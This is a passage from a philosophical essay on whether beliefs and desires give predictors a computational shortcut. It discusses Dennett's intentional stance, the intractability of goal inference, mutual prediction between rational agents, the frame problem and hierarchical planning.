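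The milder reply is that predictors start by assuming a rational agent, then correct for what they have learned about people. One of Dennett's examples is the warning that a chess player will forget about your knight once you move your queen. He granted that everyone relies on such knowledge, but insisted that it is added to a framework of rationality. He had misgivings about building a permitted amount of error into the theory itself, which he compared to a rule that a game of chess is legal as long as it contains no more than *k* illegal moves.

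The milder reply seems good enough for compression. Rationality corresponds to the bar code in Dennett's dot pictures, and mistakes are the exceptions. Listing each mistake separately would soon cancel the saving, but many mistakes follow patterns of their own. "He is bad at sums" is short and covers all the wrong change the boy gives. It doesn't predict how much change a particular customer will get, but a customer who knows it will check the amount.

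Stich preferred to drop the ideal of rationality. On his account, people describe someone's beliefs by comparing that person with themselves. They can easily describe the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes they might make too, but they struggle with people who reason very differently. These descriptions still use beliefs and desires, so the account does not contradict step 5. But it may require no compact theory of the target, because the predictor can use its own mind as the model. It also suggests that the method works best between similar minds, whereas the speed-up argument is meant to apply to any intelligent beings that live among peers.

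### Different mechanisms, same predictions

Two agents can have the same beliefs and desires but work differently inside. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, built to act like a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally produces the same actions by a different kind of computation. The same beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three equally well.

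This is useful to a predictor, who does not have to know how the target works. But Sally may take longer than Mary over some decisions and make different mistakes. A negotiator with six seconds left may want to know whether the other side will answer in two seconds or ten, and the beliefs that all three share do not determine which.

We also cannot infer which mechanism is at work from the fact that a description predicts economically. Jerry Fodor thought that talk of beliefs succeeds because the brain contains matching structures, something like sentences in an inner language. Dennett illustrates another possibility with more dot pictures. He scattered black dots most densely around five points along the row. A program then repeatedly picked three dots, one above the other, and gave them all the colour of the majority. This produced black bars with fairly sharp edges, although the process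 had no rule about ten black dots followed by ten white ones. A careful observer could tell these pictures from the original bar code, but Dennett argues that it can still be sensible to ignore the difference and describe both in the simplest way. The simplest description may therefore be best for prediction even when it is wrong about how the pattern came about.

There may also be more than one good intentional description of the same person. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have their own account of what Ella believes and wants. Suppose that out of 100 predictions about her, they are both right about 88 and both wrong about four, and each is right about four of the remaining eight. Each has been right 92 times, and if there is no pattern in their mistakes, neither can learn anything from the other. One of their eight disagreements may be about whether Ella will kill herself. Dennett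 holds that no deeper fact need settle which account describes her real beliefs. An agent can use either account most of the time, but two equally good compressions can give opposite answers to a question like this one.

### Situations nobody has observed

Rohin Shah doubted that the intentional stance alone can predict what a system will do in unfamiliar circumstances. He had in mind the prediction that an AI system will do something that leads to human extinction. He thought that prediction needs further support, for example from how the system works inside or from what its training tends to produce.

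In reply, jbkjr proposed that an intentional description should also have to predict behaviour in new situations. To find such a description, the predictor should match as closely as possible the processes that cause the behaviour. That requires assumptions about how the particular kind of mind is built and how it learns. jbkjr regarded these assumptions as additions to the intentional stance, not a replacement for it, and Shah agreed.

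The reply preserves jbkjr's account of what an agent is, but it weakens step 5. If a predictor needs to know something about the target's construction, then beliefs and desires are only part of the description it needs. For example, the path of the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon takes about 16 bits to describe under the agent model and about 26 under the device model, so both fit reasonably well. If someone moved the balloon, an agent would follow it, while a device might continue along the old route. An observer can move the balloon to find out which the triangle is, but a predictor who has to choose an action now may not have time to do that.

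### Habits, roles and statistical models

The devices in the triangle experiment in effect follow habits, and people too are sometimes better described by their habits than by their beliefs and desires. Seth Lloyd's wife could predict his usual lunch without considering what he believed about the menu. A habit takes few bits to describe if the target repeats itself, and it is quick to use because the predictor only has to look up what usually happens.

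Roles work in a similar way and cover many people at once. A customer who pays with a large note expects change from any cashier, even one who hates the job and believes the shop is about to close for good. The customer might explain this expectation by saying that cashiers want to avoid trouble, but does not have to think of that to expect the change.

Habits and roles are much less useful when something unusual happens. Nobody has a habit of responding to a secretary of state who announces that he is a KGB agent, yet Dennett could predict dozens of consequences of the announcement. If a fire alarm goes off in the shop, the customer should consider what the cashier knows and wants. An agent can rely on habits and roles for much of the day and turn to beliefs and desires for the rest. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but it means step 5 is false of many ordinary predictions.

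A more serious rival would have to work in unusual situations too. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to discover a pattern so clearly superior that people will give up talk of beliefs, except perhaps in daily life, though he grants that nothing so far predicts people better than such talk. Dennett answers that a detailed enough description of the brain is bound to predict more, but may take far too much work to use. On his view, predictions from the physical stance override those from the design stance, which override those from the intentional stance, but the greater accuracy usually requires an unbearable amount of computation. This is a good objection to following neurons one by one, but it doesn't apply to a summary that leaves out most of the brain and uses concepts other than belief and desire.

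A statistical model trained on records of what people do might arrive at such a summary, and the arguments of Dennett and of Orseau and colleagues do not exclude this. If the model also predicted well in new surroundings, a defender of step 5 could answer that it must have rediscovered beliefs and desires under other names. But treating every successful rival this way would make step 5 true by definition. Testing it requires specifying in advance what a model without beliefs and desires would look like, then checking what a trained model contains. Dennett does not rule out a better general system of description, but he invites anyone who wants to bet on one to talk to him about the odds.

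## How much computation does prediction from beliefs and desires take?

A description in terms of beliefs and desires can be short and still slow to use. "She knows the rules of chess and wants to win" is only a few words long, but predicting her next move from it takes further computation. Step 5 of the speed-up argument therefore depends on how quickly a predictor can infer the target's goals and beliefs from its behaviour and work out how the target will act on them.

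### Inferring a goal from actions

A standard model of how people infer goals is Bayesian inverse planning. The observer assumes that the target tends to choose actions that serve its goals. For each possible goal, the observer works out how likely the observed actions would be, and then takes into account how likely the goal was beforehand:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

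The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal and scales the results so that they add up to one.

Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble. She sees him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar, and she concludes that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. With some invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

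| What the son wants | Probability beforehand | Probability that he rejects the apple and eats the bar | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only to satisfy his hunger | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 11% |
| Only something sweet | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 36% |
| Both | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 53% |

To fill in the third column, the mother has to work out what a boy with each goal would do in that kitchen. Inferring a goal therefore already involves planning as the target would, once for each goal under consideration.

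Uncertainty about beliefs adds to the computation. If the mother doesn't know whether her son thinks the apple is sour or whether he thinks dinner is soon, she has four combinations of beliefs to consider for each of the three goals, or twelve cases. She can avoid most of this work by following Dennett's rule, which is to assume that the target believes the relevant truths its experience has made available. She can start from her own knowledge of the kitchen and consider other beliefs only when her son's behaviour doesn't fit.

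The psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested their model on people who watched a figure move through a maze towards one of three possible destinations. Blokpoel proved that the versions of the model used in these experiments are tractable, meaning that a computer can run them in polynomial time. But these versions assume that the target pursues only one goal at a time, and the boy in the kitchen had two goals.

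### Several goals at once

If a target may or may not have each of *n* goals, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of goals. In *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017) calculate that 2ⁿ steps would take 10.5 seconds when *n* is 20 and about 357 years when *n* is 50.

A shortcut could exist even when there are many combinations, so Blokpoel used a logic puzzle called 3SAT to show that a fast general one is unlikely. The puzzle is a list of statements such as "*X* is true, or *Y* is false, or *Z* is false", and the solver has to find out whether they can all hold together. Blokpoel turned each letter into a goal that the target may or may not have, and each statement into an observed action that the target performs only if the statement holds. A set of goals that explains all the actions is then a solution to the puzzle. A general method for inferring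 goals in polynomial time would therefore also solve 3SAT in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, looked for restrictions that make the problem easier. Seeing only a few actions, from a target with only a few actions to choose from, is not enough. According to Zeppi and Blokpoel's summary, there are two situations in which goal inference is fast:

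- The target has few goals at once, and each goal has few possible values.
- Each goal has few possible values, and one explanation is much more probable than all the others together.

The values are the different forms that a goal can take, such as big, medium or little hunger. Three goals with four values each have only 64 combinations, but three goals with a thousand values each have a billion. (In his thesis, Blokpoel had concluded that having few goals, or one clearly best explanation, was enough by itself. The later analysis added the restriction on values.)

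The speed of goal inference therefore depends on the target as well as the predictor. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki proposes that people make one another easier to interpret through teaching, imitation and social norms. Zeppi and Blokpoel think these practices could lead people to pursue fewer goals at once and to act less ambiguously. But both of the fast cases also require a limit on the number of values, and Zeppi and Blokpoel know of no social mechanism that imposes one. People might instead narrow down the possible goals before calculating, but they would then have to solve the relevance problem.

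Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, propose a way to narrow down the possible goals. Their model generates candidate goals from the subgoals that the target has already achieved, and tests only those candidates by inverse planning. If someone has fetched flour and eggs, for example, the candidates might include making a cake or pancakes. The method doesn't have to consider every possible goal, but it can miss an unusual one. Blokpoel is wary of appeals to approximation, because finding even an approximately best explanation is intractable in general. He argues that if people use a shortcut, the shortcut is the real theory of how they infer goals, and researchers should analyse that instead.

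These proofs are about the hardest cases, and people handle many ordinary ones quickly. *Implicit and explicit social mentalizing* describes an experiment by Van der Cruyssen and colleagues that recorded people's brain activity as they read sentences about someone's behaviour. The readers inferred the person's goal about 250 milliseconds after the decisive word appeared, whether or not they had been asked to look for one. Goals may still take more work than simpler cues. In *Making Smart Social Judgments Takes Time*, infants anticipating a hand's next reach were slower to look toward the object it had reached for before than toward the place it had reached.

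A predictor can also do much of this work before there is a deadline. The mother has had years to learn what her son likes, and when she needs to predict what he will do, she only has to update what she knows.

### Solving the target's problem

For some targets, working out the best action is easy. In a maze of 1,000 squares, a predictor can start at the cheese and label each square with its distance from the cheese. This takes roughly 1,000 steps and shows which way a hungry mouse should go from any square. A courier with 20 deliveries is much harder to predict, since there are more than 10¹⁸ possible routes. To predict which route a perfectly rational courier will take, a predictor has to find the shortest one, and knowing that the courier wants it doesn't make it easier to find.

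The intentional stance thus lets the predictor ignore the target's mechanism, but the predictor still has to solve the target's problem. Suppose the courier plans for ten minutes and then drives for eight hours. An equally able predictor who repeats the planning also needs ten minutes, so they predict 490 minutes of behaviour in ten, a 49-fold speed-up. Nearly all of the speed-up comes from the driving. When the target spends most of its time thinking, as in a chess game, an equally able predictor saves very little time by repeating the target's reasoning.

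The negotiator with six seconds to compare ten replies has 0.6 seconds to predict the reaction to each. If the other person would take two seconds to decide how to react and spend the rest of the minute talking, the negotiator could repeat that decision in two seconds, a speed-up of 30 over the full minute. Predicting in 0.6 seconds requires a speed-up of 100, so the prediction has to be rougher than the other person's own reasoning.

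Dennett observes that perhaps half a dozen moves in a typical chess position are worth considering. Predicting only that a player will choose one of these greatly reduces the number of lines to examine. With thirty legal moves per position, there are 810,000 lines of play over two moves for each side. With six, there are 1,296. The number still grows exponentially, however, and over forty moves for each side, six options per move give about 10⁶² lines. The predictor also has to find the six moves without studying the other 24 in depth. An experienced player can often do this at a glance, while a beginner who knows equally well what the opponent wants can't.

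### Chains of coarse predictions

Dennett sees the coarseness of intentional predictions as a strength, because a prediction that leaves out the details can serve as the starting point for another. In the case of the secretary of state's confession, Dennett can move straight from predicting the cabinet meeting to predicting the news conference without knowing what words the president would use. He also asks why it would be a bad idea to let each Oxford college create and grant degrees whenever it liked. The answer is long, but people can easily produce it by thinking of the reasons the colleges would have for acting in certain ways, the reasons this would give other people, and so on until they reach a situation nobody wants.

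A chain of ten predictions from beliefs and desires takes only ten steps. A predictor that kept three possibilities open at every step would have 59,049 sequences after ten steps. The chain avoids this because the possibilities it groups together usually lead to the same next event.

Errors add up along a chain of predictions. If each of ten predictions is 95 per cent reliable and the errors are independent, the whole chain comes true only about 60 per cent of the time. Coarse predictions help here too, because many different people can make them come true. Suppose 50 journalists each have an independent ten per cent chance of writing about the news conference. A prediction that one particular journalist will write about it is probably wrong, but the chance that at least one of them will is 99.5 per cent. However, a detail left out of the chain can matter, such as a slip of the tongue that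 becomes the main story.

### Targets more capable than the predictor

A weak chess player can't predict all of a much stronger player's moves, because anyone who could would be able to play those moves and would be just as strong. But as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out, the weak player can still predict with confidence that the stronger player will win.

If the stronger player spends two hours thinking during the game and the weaker one predicts the result in a second, the speed-up is a factor of 7,200. This saving is much larger than in the courier's case because the predictor skips the target's reasoning as well as its mechanism. The prediction works because many different sequences of moves end in the same result, and the stronger player keeps steering towards it. Dennett similarly describes human affairs as containing patterns that impose themselves with great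 vigour and absorb disturbances. In Mrs Gardner's kitchen story, for example, the caller has to slow down at a junction but still gets home with the wine.

But this prediction doesn't help the weaker player choose a move. If all thirty legal moves lead to defeat, the player will lose whichever one they choose. The prediction can help with decisions about the game as a whole, such as whether to play for money or ask for a handicap. Step 1 of the speed-up argument requires predictions that differ between the agent's options, so this kind of speed-up is enough for only some decisions.

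The predictor also needs to know what the target wants, since a grandmaster playing a child may prefer to lose. A rating can show how strong the target is. Under chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points above the opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points. This forecast requires only the two ratings, a formula and the assumption that both players are trying to win. It uses no information about what either player believes.

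### "I think that you think"

Unlike the courier, a peer often takes the predictor's expectations into account. To predict the other side's offer, a negotiator may have to consider what they expect her to accept, which depends on what they think she believes, and so on. If there are four possible views to consider at each level of this reasoning, five levels give 1,024 combinations and ten give more than a million.

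When two agents know each other's interests exactly, each level of reasoning may take only one more calculation, but the reasoning need not settle on an answer. In the game of matching pennies, two players, A and B, each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If A expects heads from B, A plays heads. If B foresees this, B plays tails. If A foresees that, A plays tails too, so B should play heads. This is what A expected at the start, so the cycle repeats and the prediction depends entirely on where one stops.

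The two players can't both simulate each other in full. If A simulates all of B's reasoning before deciding, A must take every step B takes and at least one more. If B also simulates all of A's reasoning, B must take more steps than A, which is a contradiction. Faster hardware doesn't help, because the contradiction is about the number of steps. One player can simulate the other, or each can use a shorter description of the other.

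### Rational opponents who cannot predict each other

Even unlimited computing power doesn't always make mutual prediction possible. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) describe a game of matching pennies in which, depending on how the coins fall, A wins an ice cream cone or a milk shake, or B wins a coke or a bag of chips. The loser buys the prize. They play every day, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize. Nobody can predict a random choice, so Foster and Young ask only that each player learn to predict the probability that the other will choose heads.

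Their argument is simplest for players who care only about the current day:

1. If A's prediction makes one side of the coin even slightly better, a perfectly rational A will certainly choose it.
2. If B predicts well, B will expect this and will certainly choose the other side.
3. A's prediction was then wrong, unless A foresaw B's choice, in which case A would have chosen differently. Two certain choices are therefore never compatible with two good predictions.
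4. So at least one player has to choose at random. A perfectly rational player does this only if both sides of the coin have exactly the same expected value.
5. Each player's liking for the prizes is a random draw from a continuous range, and a finite record of play allows only finitely many predictions. The probability that the two values are ever exactly equal is therefore zero.

Foster and Young extended this result to players who care about the future. Their theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is almost exactly the other's loss, and in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their options. The players are perfectly rational, know their own payoffs but not each other's, and learn only from observed actions. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever beliefs they start with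 and however they learn.

This matters for step 5 because the targets have definite desires and always act rationally on their beliefs, exactly as the intentional stance assumes. The prediction fails because the predictor acts on it and the target can respond. Scriven's contrary chooser is a similar case, but here both players only want their prizes.

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. If the prize is simply a dollar and both players know this, each can correctly predict that the other will choose heads half the time. The fourth step fails for a player who also randomises when the two sides are *nearly* equal in value, as an imperfectly rational player might. Two drivers who both want to avoid a collision are playing a different sort of game. Foster and Young also point out that an onlooker may find regularities that the players cannot use. If each player responds to how often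 the other has chosen heads, their long-run averages settle down in games like matching pennies, even though their daily predictions remain poor.

### Agents that predict themselves and each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that treat themselves as part of the world and predict their own actions along with everything else, to try to make mutual prediction consistent. Each agent considers many possible worlds and updates their probabilities as it learns more. If it gives the actual world any probability above zero at the start, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth, its predictions eventually become correct.

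The condition is hard to meet when the world contains another such agent. Suppose agent 1 has a list of strategies that agent 2 might use, but agent 2's actual strategy is missing. Adding it changes what agent 1 expects, and therefore agent 1's best strategy. That new strategy may be missing from agent 2's list. Adding it can change agent 2's strategy, and the process may go on indefinitely.

The researchers resolve this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about probabilities. An agent can ask whether the next bit of its experience has more than a certain probability of being 1. The oracle answers by averaging over all the programs that could be generating the world, including programs that consult the same oracle. The researchers proved that the oracle's answers can be consistent even when those programs use them. An agent can therefore get a prediction that already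 accounts for what the others predict, without working through the levels one by one. This is compatible with Foster and Young's result, which covers almost all payoffs from a continuous range, because the agents here have only a finite set of possible rewards.

The oracle makes the agents consistent but does not explain speed, since no program can compute its answers. All the agents that use it must also start with the same probabilities, and each may ask it only a limited number of questions per action, so each agent can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

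Under this framework, an agent can predict a peer with little computation by using itself as evidence. If two agents share most of their design, a description of both is much shorter than two separate descriptions. For example, two programs of a million bits each might take only 1,010,000 bits together. In the extreme case, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent can predict that the copy will make the same choice it does, even before it has decided and without working out the copy's beliefs and desires. The method becomes less reliable as the other agent becomes less similar.

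The researchers also compare the oracle to a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. The network always returns a prediction without simulating any regress, because most of the computation happened during training. If its predictions are imperfect, it can reason explicitly through a few levels of "I predict that you predict". This extra computation adds no new information about the other agent, but it can bring the prediction closer to what the available information supports. An agent with six seconds to reply has to decide how much of that computation to do.

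## How is the argument linked to the frame problem?

A negotiator with six seconds to answer an offer can't review everything they know, and most of it is irrelevant to the offer. The relevance problem is the question of how an agent uses relevant knowledge without examining the rest. Philosophers usually call this the frame problem, a name they took from a narrower problem in logic.

The relevance problem supports the speed-up argument because an agent that cannot examine everything it knows has a reason to use high-level descriptions. But it also threatens the argument, since a predictor who takes the intentional stance seems to need a solution to the relevance problem already, to pick out the beliefs that matter.

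### Stating what an action leaves unchanged

The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969. They wanted programs to plan by proving in logic that a series of actions would achieve a goal. Their example, which *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem* goes through, was starting a telephone conversation. They wrote down the conditions and effects of looking up a number and dialling it, but the proof failed. Their axioms didn't imply that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, so they had to add that.

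The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler case with two rules. An object has a certain colour after someone paints it that colour, and it is in a certain place after someone moves it there. Suppose a red object is in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The rules imply that the object is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changes its colour. The obvious remedy is to add *frame axioms*, which state that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position.

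Most actions don't change most properties, so a program with *M* actions and *N* properties needs almost *MN* frame axioms. With 50 actions and 100 properties, that can be about 5,000 axioms. Adding one more property, such as whether an object is wet, can require 50 more. The number of axioms grows much more slowly than exponentially, and a computer could easily store 5,000, but someone has to write them all and the program has to reason with them.

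One early shortcut was to assume that an action changes only what its definition lists. Dennett objects in *Cognitive Wheels* that every action has side effects. A robot planning to carry a plate of turkey to the table would expect the turkey to stay in the kitchen unless its designers had specified that the turkey moves with the plate.

Researchers wanted a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because new premises never remove a conclusion, and the rule has exceptions that cannot all be listed in advance. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott illustrated a problem with logics that do allow exceptions, using a case in which someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots. A simple default logic allows a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the victim survives, because this story departs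 from the default no more often than the expected one, in which the victim dies.

In 1991 Ray Reiter found a solution that stays within classical logic. He wrote one *successor-state axiom* for each property, covering everything that can change it. For colour, the axiom is roughly:

*An object has colour c after an action if and only if the action was painting it c, or it already had colour c and the action was not painting it a different colour.*

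This axiom covers all 50 actions at once, since any action not listed in it leaves the colour unchanged. A hundred properties therefore need about a hundred such axioms instead of 5,000. However, the solution is for a simplified world. The basic version of the logic leaves out hidden outside events, simultaneous actions and continuous movement, among other things (Brachman and Levesque, 2005).

Successor-state axioms are an example of exact compression, and they show again that a short description need not be quick to use. Thielscher (1998), in *Towards State Update Axioms*, calls them an optimal solution, but only to the problem of representation. A program that computes the whole state of the world after 12 actions still has to carry each of the 100 properties through each action. This takes 1,200 inferences, nearly all of which show only that a property hasn't changed. Thielscher (1999),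 in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, tackles this inferential problem with axioms that specify only how an action changes the state. The program updates what has changed and keeps the rest without further inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes the narrow problem as more or less solved.

### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett introduces the relevance problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb, so it pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this but had not worked out that the bomb would come along, and the bomb explodes.

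The designers build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels.

The third robot, R2D1, can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room while the designers shout at it to do something. It answers that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

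If R2D1 knew a million facts and took a millisecond to judge each one, it would need almost 17 minutes to judge them all. But the danger follows from two facts together, that the bomb is on the wagon and that the wagon is about to leave the room. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, which would take R2D1 nearly 16 years to judge at the same speed. Judging every set of three facts would take more than five million years.

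Adding rules about relevance to a system of this kind doesn't help. Dennett quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who pointed out that adding axioms only allows more conclusions. A system with extra axioms about relevance still derives all the useless theorems, and it also derives statements that they are irrelevant.

Better knowledge would not solve the frame problem either. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its action. It is 99.7 per cent sure that the bomb will stay on the wagon and 99.9996 per cent sure that there will be no live elephants in the room. It still has to find the fact about the bomb among all the others in time. Dennett therefore denies that the frame problem is just the problem of induction, which is about what to believe given one's evidence.

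### Why Fodor thought the problem unsolved

Jerry Fodor was pessimistic mainly because he thought anything an agent knows could turn out to be relevant to anything else. He compared this to science, where evidence for a theory can come from an unexpected field. If he is right, designers can't specify in advance which parts of its knowledge a robot should consult.

Relevance also depends on what the agent is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The fact that it can now fill the cup matters if it is making tea, while the patch of shelf where the cup stood matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could write separate rules for each context, but the robot would then have to recognise which context it was in. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, because recognising a context requires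 picking out its relevant features, and those depend on some broader context.

A fast index would not be enough to solve the frame problem, because a robot would still have to work out for itself what to look up. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second because it indexed the pages in advance, but the user has already supplied the two words.

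Another reply is that people overlook things too, so a robot needs only a rule of thumb for stopping the search. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain when to stop. He described the frame problem as an engineer's view of "Hamlet's problem", the problem of when to stop thinking.

This answer is fair as a demand for an explanation, but it does not show that no rule of thumb could be good enough. Fodor's argument rules out a boundary that is fixed in advance and never leaves out anything relevant. An agent could learn from experience where to look first, miss something now and then, and still get the battery out of the room most of the time. Philosophers disagree about how serious the difficulty is for people. Chow (2013) distinguishes six versions of the frame problem and traces much of the controversy to the idea that the problem makes human thinking computationally intractable.

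Fodor also invented an example that bears directly on high-level description. He defined a *fridgeon* as any particle that exists while his refrigerator is switched on, so when he switches it off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. In a vocabulary with many such words, the rule that most actions leave most things unchanged would be false. The rule works only with the right choice of objects and properties, and Fodor asked what makes a choice right.

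Compression suggests a partial answer. A vocabulary is good for an agent if most entries stay the same after most actions, because the agent then has little to update. By this standard, "on the wagon" is a good term and "fridgeon" is a very bad one. This explains what makes a vocabulary useful, but not how an agent finds one.

### Storing knowledge for use in time

Dennett connects the frame problem to compact description through a shortage of time. He writes that people know trillions of things, such as that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives and that a slice of bread is smaller than Mount Everest. Nobody could hold all of these as separate sentences. Brains are too small for that, but he thinks the limit on time matters more, because knowledge that an agent can't reach within the few moments available is useless to it. A creature that can solve any problem if it has a million years is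 not intelligent at all, he writes. (He adds that one need not make speed part of the meaning of intelligence. People do think quickly, and that is enough to raise the question of how.)

He concludes that any intelligent agent must have a highly efficient system for storing what it knows, and that the system must be "partly generative", meaning that it produces many facts from fewer stored elements as needed. It can't be entirely generative, with a few axioms that imply everything else, because people keep learning things from experience that don't follow from what they already knew.

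In *True Believers*, Dennett reaches a similar conclusion by noting that a machine's internal complexity explodes as designers add inputs or words. The brain is finite, compact and fast, yet it keeps learning almost without limit, so it must have avoided this explosion somehow. Dennett infers that it uses elegant principles of representation that can be extended endlessly. Human language is the only known system of this kind, which he considers the main reason to think that the brain uses a language of thought. He recommends pursuing the idea but warns that this reason amounts to asking what else it could be.

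A speaker who knows 1,000 nouns, 100 verbs and the rule "noun, verb, noun" can form 100 million sentences without having to store each one. But a thinker who had to search those sentences for a useful one would have 100 million to examine, and 10¹⁶ ordered pairs if the answer depended on two of them. The rule that saves storage therefore also makes the search enormous. This may be part of why Dennett admits in his last note that every model of a language of thought proposed so far falls victim to combinatorial explosion.

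The admission weakens the case for a language of thought, but not the case for some compact form of storage. Neither conclusion would show that an agent needs the intentional stance, because how it stores its knowledge is a separate question from whether it describes others as having beliefs and desires. In the story of the robots, the room contains a battery, a bomb and a wagon, none of which has desires. A robot could store what it knows about such things very efficiently and rescue the battery in time without having a concept of belief. It might be bad at predicting people, but showing that would take a further argument.

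Someone could also predict people very well from their beliefs and desires even if the underlying brain mechanism were wasteful. Combinatorial explosion in storage therefore supports step 4 of the speed-up argument, which concerns compression, but not step 5, which requires the compression to be intentional.

### Planning in larger steps

High-level descriptions can also shorten an agent's search for a plan. If a plan has 12 steps with ten options at each, there are a trillion possible sequences, and checking them at a million per second takes eleven and a half days. If the planner knows three landmarks that the plan has to pass through, after three, six and nine steps, it can instead run four searches of three steps each. Those searches cover 4 × 10³ = 4,000 sequences, which take four milliseconds to check.

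With *b* options per step, dividing *n* steps into stretches of *k* reduces the number of sequences from *b*ⁿ to (*n*/*k*) × *b*ᵏ. If *k* stays the same, the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan instead of exponentially. Richard Korf analysed this reduction in 1987. In *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, Montgomery and Durfee credit him and Craig Knoblock with showing that abstraction can reduce the growth from exponential to linear, and they found that it can become logarithmic when several agents work on different parts at the same time.

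The planner has to find the landmarks first. If it has 20 candidates, there are 6,840 ways to choose three and put them in order. Running all four searches for each of these would mean trying about 27 million sequences, which would take 27 seconds. This is still far less than eleven days, as long as three of the candidates lie on a good route.

Programs that plan in this way are called hierarchical planners. They first solve a simplified problem that leaves out some of the conditions, then fill in the missing actions one level of detail at a time (Knoblock 1994). *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (Knoblock 1991) sets out the assumptions on which the full reduction depends. One of these is that the planner can always fill in the details without going back to change the abstract plan.

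Bäckström and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, show that the wrong abstraction can be worse than none. Their example amounts to a tower of paired switches, all off at the start. The planner has to turn on both switches in the top pair. It can flip a left switch only while both switches in the pair below are off, and a right switch only while both are on. It can flip either switch in the bottom pair at any time.

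The abstract plan determines which switch in each pair the planner flips first. If it is the left one, the planner flips it while the pair below is still off, turns that pair on and then flips the right one. It deals with every pair once, so ten pairs take 20 moves. If the right switch comes first, the planner has to turn the pair below on and then off again. This doubles the work at each lower level, so ten pairs take 2,046 moves and twenty pairs take more than two million.

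Both abstractions meet the condition that the planner never has to go back. Alpine, a program Knoblock designed to find good abstractions automatically, may produce either one. Bäckström and Jonsson also proved that there is probably no fast general way to choose, among the abstractions Alpine allows, one that still permits the shortest plan. An ordinary planner that uses a simple rule of thumb and no abstraction solves the switch problem quickly.

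Abstraction can therefore overcome combinatorial explosion, but only if the agent has found a suitable abstraction. To find one, the agent must decide which conditions it can safely leave until later, which is the relevance problem again. It might do this work long before it needs to act quickly, or inherit the result from evolution. Landmarks and switches also don't involve beliefs or desires, so the success of abstraction in planning is no evidence that other agents require an intentional description.

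### How intentions narrow the options

An agent's own intentions can reduce its search too. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) note in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the world changes while an agent is thinking. An agent that worked out the best action afresh at every moment would often finish after its assumptions had stopped being true. They propose that an agent should settle on partial plans and then rarely reconsider them.

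Someone who has decided to attend a meeting must now work out how to get there, and can ignore any option that would make them miss it. The plan can leave many details open. If they intend to buy a book on the way, they don't have to decide yet which credit card to use, but they do have to keep some means of paying. A plan to spend all their cash at lunch might therefore conflict with the purchase, depending on how they mean to pay.

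In this design, a filter compares each new option with the agent's plans and passes on only the compatible ones for deliberation. If the filter removes seven options out of ten at each of 12 steps, the number of sequences drops from a trillion to 531,441. The filter has to take much less computation than the deliberation it saves. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, checking only whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a computer can do in polynomial time. Such a filter may let through some incompatible options or block some compatible ones.

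A good agent must sometimes reconsider its plans. If the building is on fire, the agent should not dismiss leaving because it would conflict with the meeting. The design therefore includes an override, which submits an incompatible option for consideration if it meets certain conditions that Bratman and colleagues did not specify. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, finds the later proposals for these conditions either too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. An override that always predicted the result of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary, so one that takes little computation has to be imperfect. He proposes that an agent reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can check with almost no effort. Someone with tickets for a Broadway musical, for instance, might reconsider on hearing that a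 favourite artist is playing nearer home that night.

This again manages the relevance problem rather than solving it, since the designer has to decide which alarms deserve attention. But it supports the speed-up argument in a way that storage and landmarks do not, because an intention also serves as a prediction. People who have decided to attend a meeting can plan the rest of the day on the assumption that they will be there, without simulating themselves to find out. A description in terms of intentions therefore saves an agent a great deal of work when it predicts its own behavior.

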